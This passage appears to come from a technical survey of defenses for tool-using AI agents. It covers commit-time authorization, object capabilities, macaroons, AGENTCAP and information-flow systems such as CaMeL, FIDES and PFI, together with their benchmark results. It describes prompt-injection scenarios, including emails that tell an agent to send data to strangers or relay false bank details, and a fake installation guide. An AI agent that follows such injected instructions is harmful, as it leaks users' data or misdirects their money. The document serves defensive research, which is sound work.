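Santos-Grueiro also proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that every change made through such a service had a complete and valid justification at that moment. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

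- Every protected change goes through the service's check.
- The check and the change form one indivisible step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters.
- The services that issue evidence are honest and never reuse an identifier.
- For reservations, the clocks are accurate to within ε.

Some of the proofs are counterexamples that show why these assumptions are needed. A single write that bypasses the service can break the guarantee, and so can a policy that omits a relevant fact. The proofs cover a mathematical model, not the Python code, crash recovery or policy changes. Neither of the two-service prototypes fully met the condition on issuers. One took the ticket version from what the agent had observed instead of from the approval record, as required.

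### Two payments from one budget

Sometimes what changes is a total that several agents share. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each try to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 9; since 9 + 1 ≤ 10, the policy allows the transfer | | 9 |
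| 2 | | Reads 9; the policy allows the transfer | 9 |
| 3 | Transfers 1 | | 10 |
| 4 | | Transfers 1 | 11 |

Both checks were correct when the system made them, but together the agents overspent. ScopeGate's money ceiling wouldn't catch this, because it limits each payment separately. A database that looks only for conflicting changes to accounts might also miss it, since the transfers touch different accounts. The conflict is between what one transfer changes and what the other's rule reads:

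W(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅

Here W(A) is everything that A's transfer changes, including the team total, and R(B) is everything the policy reads to decide on B's.

Peng and Wu's standard for correct behavior is policy-state serializability. The outcome must be one that the actions could produce if they ran one at a time in some order, each permitted by the policy just before it took effect. If A goes first, B reads 10 and the policy blocks it, because 10 + 1 exceeds the limit of 10. If B goes first, the policy blocks A, so neither order gives a total of 11.

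MasuGate locks a team's budget while it evaluates the policy and makes the transfer, but other teams' transfers can continue. In a test with 256 attempted transfers and room in the budget for 50, uncoordinated checks allowed about 80, while MasuGate allowed exactly 50. A single lock for the whole system was equally safe, but when each transfer took an extra ten milliseconds, MasuGate completed 64% more transfers per second.

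Commit-time authorization could also stop the second transfer by treating "the team has spent 9" as a premise, but it would then stop the transfer even if the limit were 20.

Human approval lengthens the gap between checking the budget and making the purchase. While a manager considers one purchase, another can use up the budget. MasuGate can check again when the manager answers, but in a test where competing purchases arrived during the wait, this invalidated every pending approval. Reserving the money at the start preserved all of them, but it also ties up money for purchases the manager may reject.

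### AID-Guard and lost replies

A service can check a request correctly and still carry it out twice. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a user who approves one reimbursement email with a fixed recipient and attachment. The email service sends the message, but its reply to the agent gets lost. If the agent tries again, the recipient may get two copies.

AID-Guard has three checkpoints before the email service acts. The first ties the request to the current session. The second uses up the user's confirmation and issues a single-use credential. The third accepts that credential at the component that holds the email service login. Each checkpoint rechecks the facts it depends on. A final check, at the commit point, compares the request with the approved one and requires the email service to enforce any conditions that depend on its current state. If someone swaps the attachment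 after the third checkpoint, the final check fails.

When a reply goes missing, AID-Guard counts the approval as used. It allows one replacement only after the email service confirms that it did not send the original and will block any late delivery. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* that single-use credentials are not enough for this, because an agent that replans or retries may request a new credential for the same action. The issuer therefore has to keep a lasting record of how many times the user agreed to that action.

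Tong and colleagues tested AID-Guard against a completely compromised agent that submitted 44 attacks directly. AID-Guard blocked all 44 and allowed 44 matching legitimate requests. In 210 trials with Stripe's test system, every outcome was as predicted.

Agents completed far fewer harmless tasks with AID-Guard. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 instead of 41, and Qwen3 Max completed 25 instead of 42. Most of the additional failures occurred when an agent called an approved tool with unapproved arguments. The approved calls came from the benchmark's reference solutions, so an agent could fail by solving a task in another reasonable way. In a separate experiment, a looser form of approval that allowed up to three calls of a given type recovered some of the lost tasks and still let no attack succeed. The prototype also increased the median time per action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds.

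### EffectMatch and hidden changes

A request may not reveal all of its effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. That change sets off a database trigger (a rule that runs automatically after certain changes), which creates a notification that nobody approved. A check of the request alone would find nothing wrong.

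Their system, EffectMatch, has the application approve an outcome in advance. Here the only approved change is the invoice's status, from pending to paid. The approval works once and only for the current state of the task. EffectMatch runs the command in a database transaction that it holds open, collects the resulting changes and compares them with the approval. If A is the set of approved changes and E the set of actual ones, EffectMatch commits the transaction only if it can establish that E is complete and that

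E = A.

In the invoice example, E includes the notification, so EffectMatch cancels both changes. It also records the rejection, so that another program won't continue as if the invoice had been paid.

The researchers wrote approved outcomes for 12 business tasks before running them, then introduced errors such as missing writes and altered values. EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong outcomes and accepted all 36 error-free runs. A simpler system that canceled the work whenever a tool reported an error accepted all 117, because the tools reported no errors. EffectMatch typically added about one millisecond in these local tests. On a PostgreSQL database, checking that no change could go unobserved raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

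EffectMatch also made no mistakes on a larger set of 206 tasks, but there the approved outcomes came from earlier correct runs. This result shows that the comparison works, but it doesn't show whether an application could specify the right outcome beforehand. That is easy for an invoice but would be much harder for a request to resolve a customer's complaint, where the right changes depend on what the agent discovers.

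AID-Guard and EffectMatch could work together. AID-Guard controls which request reaches a service and how many times it can take effect, but a trigger could still add an unapproved change. EffectMatch would catch that change if it could inspect the result before the service committed it.

### Services that offer no atomic check

Many outside services won't hold a transaction open or check another company's approvals. Peng and Wu acknowledge that MasuGate can't guarantee anything the service itself can't enforce. EffectMatch can inspect the result afterward and stop any work that depends on it, but it can't reverse what the service has already done.

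A lost reply is also harder to resolve with such a service. The agent's side can record that it sent a refund request, but *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that this doesn't give the receiving service a record for recognizing duplicates. According to *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), the outcome stays unknown until the service offers a way to resolve it, such as a status query or a safe way to repeat the request. Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, adds that a missing acknowledgment doesn't give permission to issue the refund again. AID-Guard follows the same principle and never retries automatically when the service has no way to resolve the outcome. If the refund was never sent, the customer may then have to wait until a person investigates.

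Some web services support a limited atomic check. A program can attach an If-Match condition to a request so that the service makes the change only if the resource is still at a given version. This prevents an agent from overwriting somebody's recent edit, but it offered no protection in Santos-Grueiro's tests when the owner withdrew an approval without changing the ticket. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that services should also accept an identifier for the agent's whole task and conditions based on what the task has read. The service could then reverse all of a task's effects together.

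### Actions that nobody can undo

Some effects cannot be reversed, which makes the commit point more important. *Atomix* (2026) presents a system that sorts tool calls by whether it can undo them. The system makes file edits immediately and reverses them if the task fails, but holds emails and money transfers until the task commits. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a similar rule for several agents working at once. Each tool must either come with a way to restore the earlier state or wait until every agent ahead of the calling agent in the order has committed.

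However, waiting for the right moment to release an action doesn't ensure that the action is authorized. When Santos-Grueiro ran Atomix with checks on resources but not on approvals, it released ten publications, six of them unauthorized. All ten had met Atomix's own conditions for release. With the permission check added, only the four authorized publications went ahead.

Reversing an action may not undo all of its consequences. By the time an agent cancels a hotel booking it made by mistake, the traveler may already have bought a nonrefundable flight for the same dates. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* calls this phantom compensation, because the correction cancels the booking but doesn't undo what someone did relying on it.

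### Facts missing from the policy

An atomic check covers only the facts that its policy names. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes a system that ties each permission to an exact action and a chosen set of facts, such as who holds the authority and which policy applies, and compares them again at the commit point. In a test where those facts changed after the first check, the system stopped all 4,403 actions that had become invalid and allowed all 5,899 that were still valid. Checking only at the start let all 4,403 invalid actions through.

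Shu then ran the system on the test suite published with CONTINUITY, and 25% of the 2,560 attacks produced an invalid effect. The system stopped every attack that altered a fact it checked, but other attacks depended on facts its policy didn't cover, including where data had come from. CONTINUITY stopped all the attacks, but this is weaker evidence of its effectiveness because its developers designed the suite.

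Adding every available fact would let harmless changes block legitimate work, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' database tests. However, someone will probably complain about blocked work, while a missing fact may go unnoticed until an unauthorized action succeeds.

A permission can also be complete and current but one that the system should never have granted. Shu ran 2,847 attacked AgentDojo episodes with the commit-time check but without a component that judged the agent's proposals beforehand. The attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time, the same rate as with no protection. The check compared each action with the one the system had accepted earlier, and the two matched when the attacker had chosen the action from the start.

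## What object capabilities prevent and what they do not

Capabilities limit which objects a request can refer to, so they take effect before a check at the commit point. In an object-capability system such as Hardy's KeyKOS, a program can act on an object only through a reference it holds.

### Why the compiler stops being confused

Miller and colleagues trace the protection to two properties. "No ambient authority" means that a program must select the permission it uses for each request. "No designation without authority" means that whatever identifies an object also carries permission to use it. The second property implies the first, because a program that identifies an object this way also selects the permission it uses. Access control lists cannot have the second property, because they rely on names that are separate from permissions.

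Tymshare's "switch hats" call provided only the first property.

| Design | How the compiler identifies the debugging file | Which permission applies | A customer asks for (SYSX)BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | A name the customer typed | Both, automatically | The compiler overwrites it |
| "Switch hats" | A name the customer typed | The one the compiler selects | The request fails only if the compiler selects the customer's authority |
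| Capabilities | A reference the customer supplied | The one in the reference | The customer has no such reference to supply |

Hardy thought it a sign of poor design that one mechanism specified which file the compiler should write and another gave it permission to write there. Tymshare's rule for opening a file had already grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Capabilities replaced so many of these special mechanisms that Hardy's later systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists.

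A deputy that holds capabilities can still use the wrong one. If a programming error made the compiler write the debugging output through its own capability for (SYSX)STAT, the statistics would be lost. Miller and colleagues therefore say that a program must keep track of what each reference is for. Capabilities make that easier because a reference arrives as part of the request it belongs to.

### Taking access back

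Once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, which led many people to believe that capability systems could not revoke access. Miller and colleagues describe a 1974 technique that makes revocation possible. Suppose Alice can use Carol's service and wants to lend that access to Bob. Alice creates a forwarder with a separate control, gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the control. Bob's messages pass through the forwarder to Carol. When Alice uses the control to stop the forwarder, Bob still holds his reference to it, but his messages no longer reach Carol. If Bob has passed the reference on to Ted, Ted loses access too.

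An agent's runtime could lend out a mailbox through a forwarder and stop the forwarder when the task ends. Every use goes through the forwarder, so revocation takes effect at the next message. Revoking an access token might take effect only when the token expires. A message that the forwarder has already passed on can still take effect after revocation, so the service still needs an atomic check.

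### Narrowing a permission with macaroons

Forwarders suit a single system that can keep references unforgeable. Companies usually pass permissions to each other as tokens. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it.

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short signature. Nobody can produce the signature without the key or work backward from the signature to the key. In one of their examples, a storage service with a secret key K issues a macaroon for all its data chunks, identified by a random number n. Two holders in turn then add a restriction, called a caveat:

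s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunk ∈ {100..500}")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read")

The last macaroon contains n, the two caveats and s₂, but not the earlier signatures. Its holder can add a third caveat by using s₂ as the next key. Removing the read-only caveat would require s₁, which the holder cannot work out from s₂. The service recomputes the chain from K, then tests each caveat against the request. A request to read chunk 235 passes, but a request to write to it or to read chunk 600 fails.

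Caveats can also restrict when a macaroon can be used and from which network address, or require fresh proof from another service, for example that the user is logged in there. Macaroons take so little computation to make that they can expire after a few seconds, which reduces the need for separate revocation.

Macaroons allow attenuation without a central server, which suits agents that hand work to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes CAPMAS, a system that matches permissions to the meaning of a task and passes them on as macaroons. The paper points out that a model may help choose the permissions, and that the cryptography only ensures that later delegation cannot widen them.

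Macaroons lack one protection that object capabilities have. In an object-capability system, Alice can give Bob a reference only if she already has access to him. A macaroon is just text, so its holder can send it anywhere. If it enters a model's context, injected instructions might cause the agent to reveal it, so the runtime should keep macaroons out of the context.

### Attacks that capabilities miss

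In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They proved that using capabilities does not guarantee that a program meets this definition.

In their model, parts of a program run with different principals' permissions, and the attacker supplies the code for one part. The attacker wants to change certain memory locations. Suppose one of these locations, x, ends up with the value v. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if at least one of two conditions always holds for every such location:

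1. The attacker has no control. Whatever code the attacker supplies, x ends up with v.
2. The attacker did not need the deputy. Some code running alone with the attacker's own permissions could also leave v in x.

If both conditions fail, the attacker has influenced the location through permissions that belong to somebody else.

Rajani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of confused deputy attack. In explicit designation, the attacker gives the deputy a reference to the target, as the Tymshare customer did by typing a file name. Capabilities stop this because the attacker cannot supply a reference it has no right to use. In implicit designation, the deputy already has the reference, and the attacker influences what the deputy does with it.

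Their simplest example of implicit designation has two locations. The attacker can write to *a* but not to *b*, and a trusted deputy runs one command:

b := contents of a

Whatever value the attacker puts in *a* ends up in *b*. The first condition fails because the attacker controls the result, and the second fails because the attacker has no permission to write to *b*. The deputy used its own capability for the location it meant to change, so a capability system would not block the write. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection through a web server that has permission to write to a protected database.

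Someone could reply that the deputy has a bug. Miller and colleagues wrote that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, and they said only that an attack in which a malicious party designates a forbidden object "simply cannot occur." The proof is consistent with that claim, but it refutes the broader belief that capabilities eliminate confused deputies.

### What it takes to rule out every attack

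Some influence is legitimate. For instance, a customer's source code should affect the customer's bill, even though the customer cannot write to the billing file. The definition therefore lets programmers endorse the parts of a program that are meant to act on an outsider's input, and exempts those parts.

Capabilities alone prevent confused deputy attacks if neither the unendorsed trusted code nor the initial memory contains a reference to a location that the attacker wants but cannot write to. Rajani and colleagues call these restrictions "extremely strong" and say they make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's compiler permanently holds a capability for the statistics file, so it could meet them only if its programmers endorsed the code that writes the statistics.

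Provenance tracking needs fewer conditions because it checks the data as well as the reference. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and checks the label before a write. The deputy can keep its capability for *b* because the check will detect that the value came from *a*.

A simple version of the tracking follows only direct copying, so it catches the attack above but misses one in which the attacker's data only affects whether the deputy writes 41 or 42. The full version also records what influenced each decision in the program, and it prevents every attack in the model without restricting the deputy's code or memory. It takes more computing time and blocks some harmless programs, including one that copies data from a less trusted location when no attacker is present.

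*Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026) generalizes this concern into the rule that an action may use only permissions that all its causes carry, unless somebody explicitly authorizes a combination. An invoice payment would need such an authorization, because the email that prompts it carries no permission at the bank.

The 2016 definition covers unwanted changes but not leaks, so it does not apply to an attack like EchoLeak, where the harm comes from what an outsider learns.

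### One mailbox and one address

A language model outputs text, so it cannot hold an unforgeable reference. The runtime has to hold the references and give the model labels for them. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a support mailbox and send a daily summary to the user's manager, Priya. The runtime creates one reference that permits reading this mailbox and another that permits sending messages to Priya. When the model writes "mailbox" or "manager", the runtime looks up the label in this task's table of references.

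Suppose an agent is summarizing a mailbox, and one email contains an instruction to send the summary to a stranger. The model may follow the instruction and explicitly designate the stranger by writing their address, but the attack still fails because the runtime's capability table has no entry for that address. This protection is lost if the runtime accepts any address the model writes and sends the message from the user's account, because that restores ambient authority.

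In another email, the sender asks the agent to tell Priya that a supplier has new bank details. The agent reads the mailbox and sends Priya a report, both as the user intended, and the report, which Priya trusts, includes the false claim. The mailbox corresponds to *a* in the proof and the report to *b*. The sender could have written to Priya directly, but could not have done so in the assistant's name.

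The table also gives less protection as it grows. If the user adds an outside accountant who should receive invoices, an email could persuade the model to send a customer's private complaint to the accountant. The agent is allowed to use both addresses but has picked the wrong one. In general, as Zhou and Zhang explain, information an agent finds may influence its decisions without gaining the power to authorize anything. The table keeps emails from adding recipients, but not from influencing which recipient the model picks or what it writes.

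*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds control over where data can go. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly, and the compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code uses. Private data arrives in a wrapper, and the agent's code can transform the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities and so cannot send or save anything. If the support mailbox returned its messages in wrappers, a program that tried to email the complaint to the accountant would not compile.

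Two models each faced 131 attempts to extract secrets. Most used injected text, but in 11 the user's own prompt asked for the secrets. Neither model leaked a secret when the data was wrapped. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 attempts and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Writing programs instead of making ordinary tool calls did not make agents much worse at their work. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote programs. On a software benchmark, MiniMax scored 41.7% with programs and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls.

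TACIT does not check whether an answer is correct. When a separate trusted model summarizes wrapped messages, the summary stays wrapped but may still repeat the false bank details. Odersky and colleagues also treat leaks through timing as out of scope, and the compiler does not check outside programs that the agent starts.

### AGENTCAP

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines short-lived tokens with a check on where a tool call's arguments came from. Each time the model proposes a call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a token. The signed token is bound to one agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and has an expiry time and a call limit. A gateway in front of the MCP server verifies the token immediately before forwarding the call.

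In their banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must already hold a token for reading the balance. If one agent delegates a token to another, the action and resource stay the same, and the lifetime and number of calls cannot increase. The declared purpose must be on an approved list, but because the model declares it, it is no evidence of what the agent is really doing.

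By Miller and colleagues' standard, this token is not a capability for a particular payee, because it covers the bank account's transfers in general and the model still supplies the payee as text. To compensate, AGENTCAP's policy engine checks the payee's provenance before issuing the token. It rejects a payee that appears only in untrusted content and accepts one that also appears in the user's request. However, the token's published fields do not include the payee, so the gateway depends on the trusted wrapper around the agent's tools to forward the same arguments that the policy engine checked. If the wrapper could forward different arguments, AGENTCAP would itself have a time-of-check flaw.

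Suresh and Gao tested it on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP | Change in tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −3.9 points |
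| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | −2.0 points |

Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which involves no tool call. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, and the rest used a protected argument whose value came through a field that nobody had labeled untrusted. The policies were the same for both models, so these gaps were also present when GPT-5.4 scored zero. That result was evidently due partly to the model and not only to AGENTCAP, and a different attacker might find the gaps. Suresh and Gao ran each test only once, and they leave attackers who adapt to the defense for future work.

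On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AGENTCAP stopped about as many attacks as Progent and completed more of the tasks that were not under attack (78% versus 68%). The comparison favors AGENTCAP in one respect, because a model generated Progent's policies during the run, whereas Suresh and Gao prepared a policy for each of AgentDojo's four domains in advance, with access to the benchmark's task descriptions. Such policies are easy to get wrong. Their analysis tool showed that under a customer-service policy, no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another ruled out.

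### Services that expect names and tokens

Few outside services accept capabilities. A bank's interface typically takes an account number as text and a token that covers much more than one payment. A runtime can give the agent a reference to a single payee, but some program must turn that reference into an account number and a broad token. That program is also a deputy, although it can be small and consist of ordinary code.

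Zhou and Zhang describe one such intermediary, SUDP. It keeps the service's credentials away from the agent and carries out only the one operation that matches a standardized description the user has approved. These protections fail if the agent can also reach the bank another way, such as by running a command that finds a stored token. Hardy's warning about adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms applies to most current agents.

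Birgisson and colleagues list speed, wide applicability and easy adoption as reasons for services to keep ordinary tokens, and they designed macaroons to preserve all three. A service can start using macaroons without waiting for others, but in the standard design, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it. A developer can also put capabilities on the agent's side, as TACIT does, and leave the services unchanged. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of code, and describing the tools for an airline or a shop took a few hundred more.

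### What to grant for an open-ended task

Somebody still has to choose which references the agent gets. This is easy when the request names its objects. An agent that summarizes the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools for that repository, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). In practice, people grant far more access than is needed. The paper cites one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

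*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make narrow grants more practical. Companies assign permissions by job role because nobody could adjust each employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out which permissions the task needs when assigning it. If the program never gives the agent a credential, no injected instruction can make the agent misuse it.

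The invoice is harder, because the user's request doesn't say whom to pay. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a basic difficulty with agents, whose plans are often incomplete when the user grants permission. The agent can't pay the invoice without a reference to the payee, but giving it a reference to every possible payee would bring back the original problem.

In *Trident* (2026), a model chooses a rule before the agent reads the email and leaves the details blank until later. The rule might allow one payment to a vendor already on file. The model picks the rule from a fixed library and can tighten it, for example by adding the "at most $2,500" in a user's request, but cannot loosen it or write its own. A payment to a stranger's account would fail because the account isn't on file, but so would a payment to a new supplier. An email could also still direct the payment to the wrong vendor on file.

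Adding payees to the list for convenience is risky, as Tran-Truong and colleagues found when they added one destination to DelegateGuard's first grant. A reference to an account does not help with the decision because it does not show whether the account number came from the user, the company's vendor list or a stranger.

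## Tracking where each argument came from

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, can show whether an account number came from the user, the vendor list or a stranger. The system labels each piece of data, for example as "trusted" or "untrusted", and passes the label on to anything derived from it. Before a tool call runs, the system checks the labels on its arguments against a policy. Progent's rules check an argument's value rather than its source. SEAGENT also tracks sources, but it labels whole tools and agents instead of individual values.

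Labels are hard to track through a language model. Older trackers followed values through a program's memory, but *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may paraphrase, summarize or translate what it reads, or let it influence which tool to call next. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's output which inputs shaped it. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so once a model reads an email from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards has to be treated as untrusted.

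### One model plans and another reads

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern from 2023 and keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the design.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent has read any outside data.
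2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from a text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter keeps a label on every value and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a quarterly report to the company's new auditor, whose address is in a document from an outside firm.

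| Step in the program | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Read the outside firm's document | Text | Untrusted |
| Have the second model find the auditor's address | An address | Untrusted, because it came from the document |
| Read the quarterly report | A file | Trusted |
| Email the report to the address | A tool call | Trusted decision, untrusted recipient |

If the document contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox, the second model may try to follow it, but that model has no tools and the program has no step that forwards anything. Only the planner determines which calls can run and in what order, a property Foerster and colleagues call control flow integrity.

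A program can run as planned even when an attacker has changed its arguments. If somebody has replaced the auditor's address with their own, the program sends them the report. A policy can prevent this by requiring the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, but it will also block the email when the address is genuine, because both addresses have the same label. Somebody then has to confirm the address or get it from a trusted source.

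CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities", but they are not capabilities in Hardy's sense, because a label permits nothing by itself. A label describes a value, and the interpreter checks it before allowing a call, so labels protect only calls that go through the interpreter. But they can catch attacks that object capabilities miss, such as the copying attack in the 2016 proof.

### How AgentDojo scores a defense

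Most of these systems have reported results on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that includes the rent task. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. In one Slack task, which closely resembles the auditor example, the user asks the agent to invite Dora and says her email address is on her website.

The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same environment gives

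40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases.

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. They report the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed correctly during one, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was met.

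Researchers were expected to write new attacks aimed at each defense, not to treat the supplied attacks as a final test. A score of zero against the supplied attacks therefore needs support from an argument about the defense's design.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one step at a time, unlike CaMeL's. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask an isolated model about it, or open it. Opening it makes the planner's whole context untrusted, which restricts later tool calls.

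FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label is "trusted" only if every input was trusted. A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data, and combining two sources leaves only the people who may read both:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Cara.

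FIDES has two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. The second permits data to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Policies can also set different requirements for different arguments. When an agent sends a message, for example, FIDES can require a trusted recipient but accept a body drawn from a web search.

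After Costa and colleagues removed cases that AgentDojo misjudged, 152 of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o agent. Hiding data in variables without checking policies reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. They had marked a field as untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company would have to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

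The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Defense | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In the second row, labels spread so far that the policy blocks almost everything useful once the planner has read one untrusted Slack message. Hiding the message in a variable recovers some of the loss. Hiding data brought little benefit in the travel tasks because the policies already allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables in those tasks.

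Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. Much of that gap was due to the model, GPT-4o. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, hiding data reduced task completion by only 6.3% when the policy checks were off. But some of the loss is intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

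### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides the work between a trusted agent with full access and an untrusted agent whose access token covers little or no private data. The trusted agent refers to outside text by an identifier, and the untrusted agent reads the text itself. Before outside data enters a privileged call or the final answer, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) shows the user the data and its source and asks whether to proceed. In the auditor example, the user would see the address and the document it came from.

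PFI also prompts the user before the trusted agent follows instructions it has found. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the search returns a guide from a fake repository. The guide doesn't need to hijack the agent, because the user already asked the agent to follow a guide.

With GPT-4o on a modified AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 81% of tasks for an undefended agent and in none with PFI. The share of tasks the agent completed while resisting attack rose from 12% to 62%. These results count every alert as a stopped attack, so the attack success rate is zero only if the user refuses every time an attack raises an alert. PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked before every call.

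PFI took 63% longer than the undefended agent on AgentDojo and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. On a set of command-line tasks, it took more than three times as long. When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL and FIDES for agents that operate a computer, CaMeL used 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sends the planner the full history at every step.

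| | CaMeL | FIDES | PFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has a label | Every value in the program | Messages, tool results and arguments | Tool results, along with their sources |
| When it intervenes | The labels break the policy for a call | The labels break the policy for a call | Untrusted data is about to enter a privileged call or the final answer, or become an instruction |
| Can the plan change after reading? | Only along branches written in advance | Yes, but opening a variable restricts later calls | Yes, if the user approves the text |

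### Fewer interruptions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say that systems like FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it gives the defended agent no human help, while the undefended agent acts as if a person had approved everything. In products such as GitHub Copilot, people do have to approve consequential calls, so a defense that can show that some calls are safe saves them work.

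The PRUDENTIA system adds to FIDES a planner that knows the labels and policies and tries to avoid violations. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each call that follows from it. If a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. But a user who endorses an email without noticing an injected eleventh item approves that item too, and the calls that follow from it no longer need separate approval.

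With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without human involvement, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential call. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 versus 37 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73% versus 76%). Kolluri and colleagues assumed, without testing real users, that users would approve the calls in successful runs and stop any attack.

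On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, no attack diverted PRUDENTIA, and it needed no approvals. Attacks diverted undefended agents in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. These tasks suit the method unusually well, because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading anything a stranger has written.

### Plans for a screen the planner cannot see

An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before every click, but Foerster and colleagues found that most situations were predictable enough for the planner to write a branch for each in advance. A plan might tell the second model to describe the screen, check whether a cookie notice is visible, and close the notice only if it is. Plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while plans for operating a computer averaged 41 calls and 40 branches.

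They report that the protected agent, when allowed five attempts, keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Of the 109 tasks in the set for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 within five. A user who asks for one purchase or one email gets something closer to the first-attempt rate, unless the system can dependably choose among several plans.

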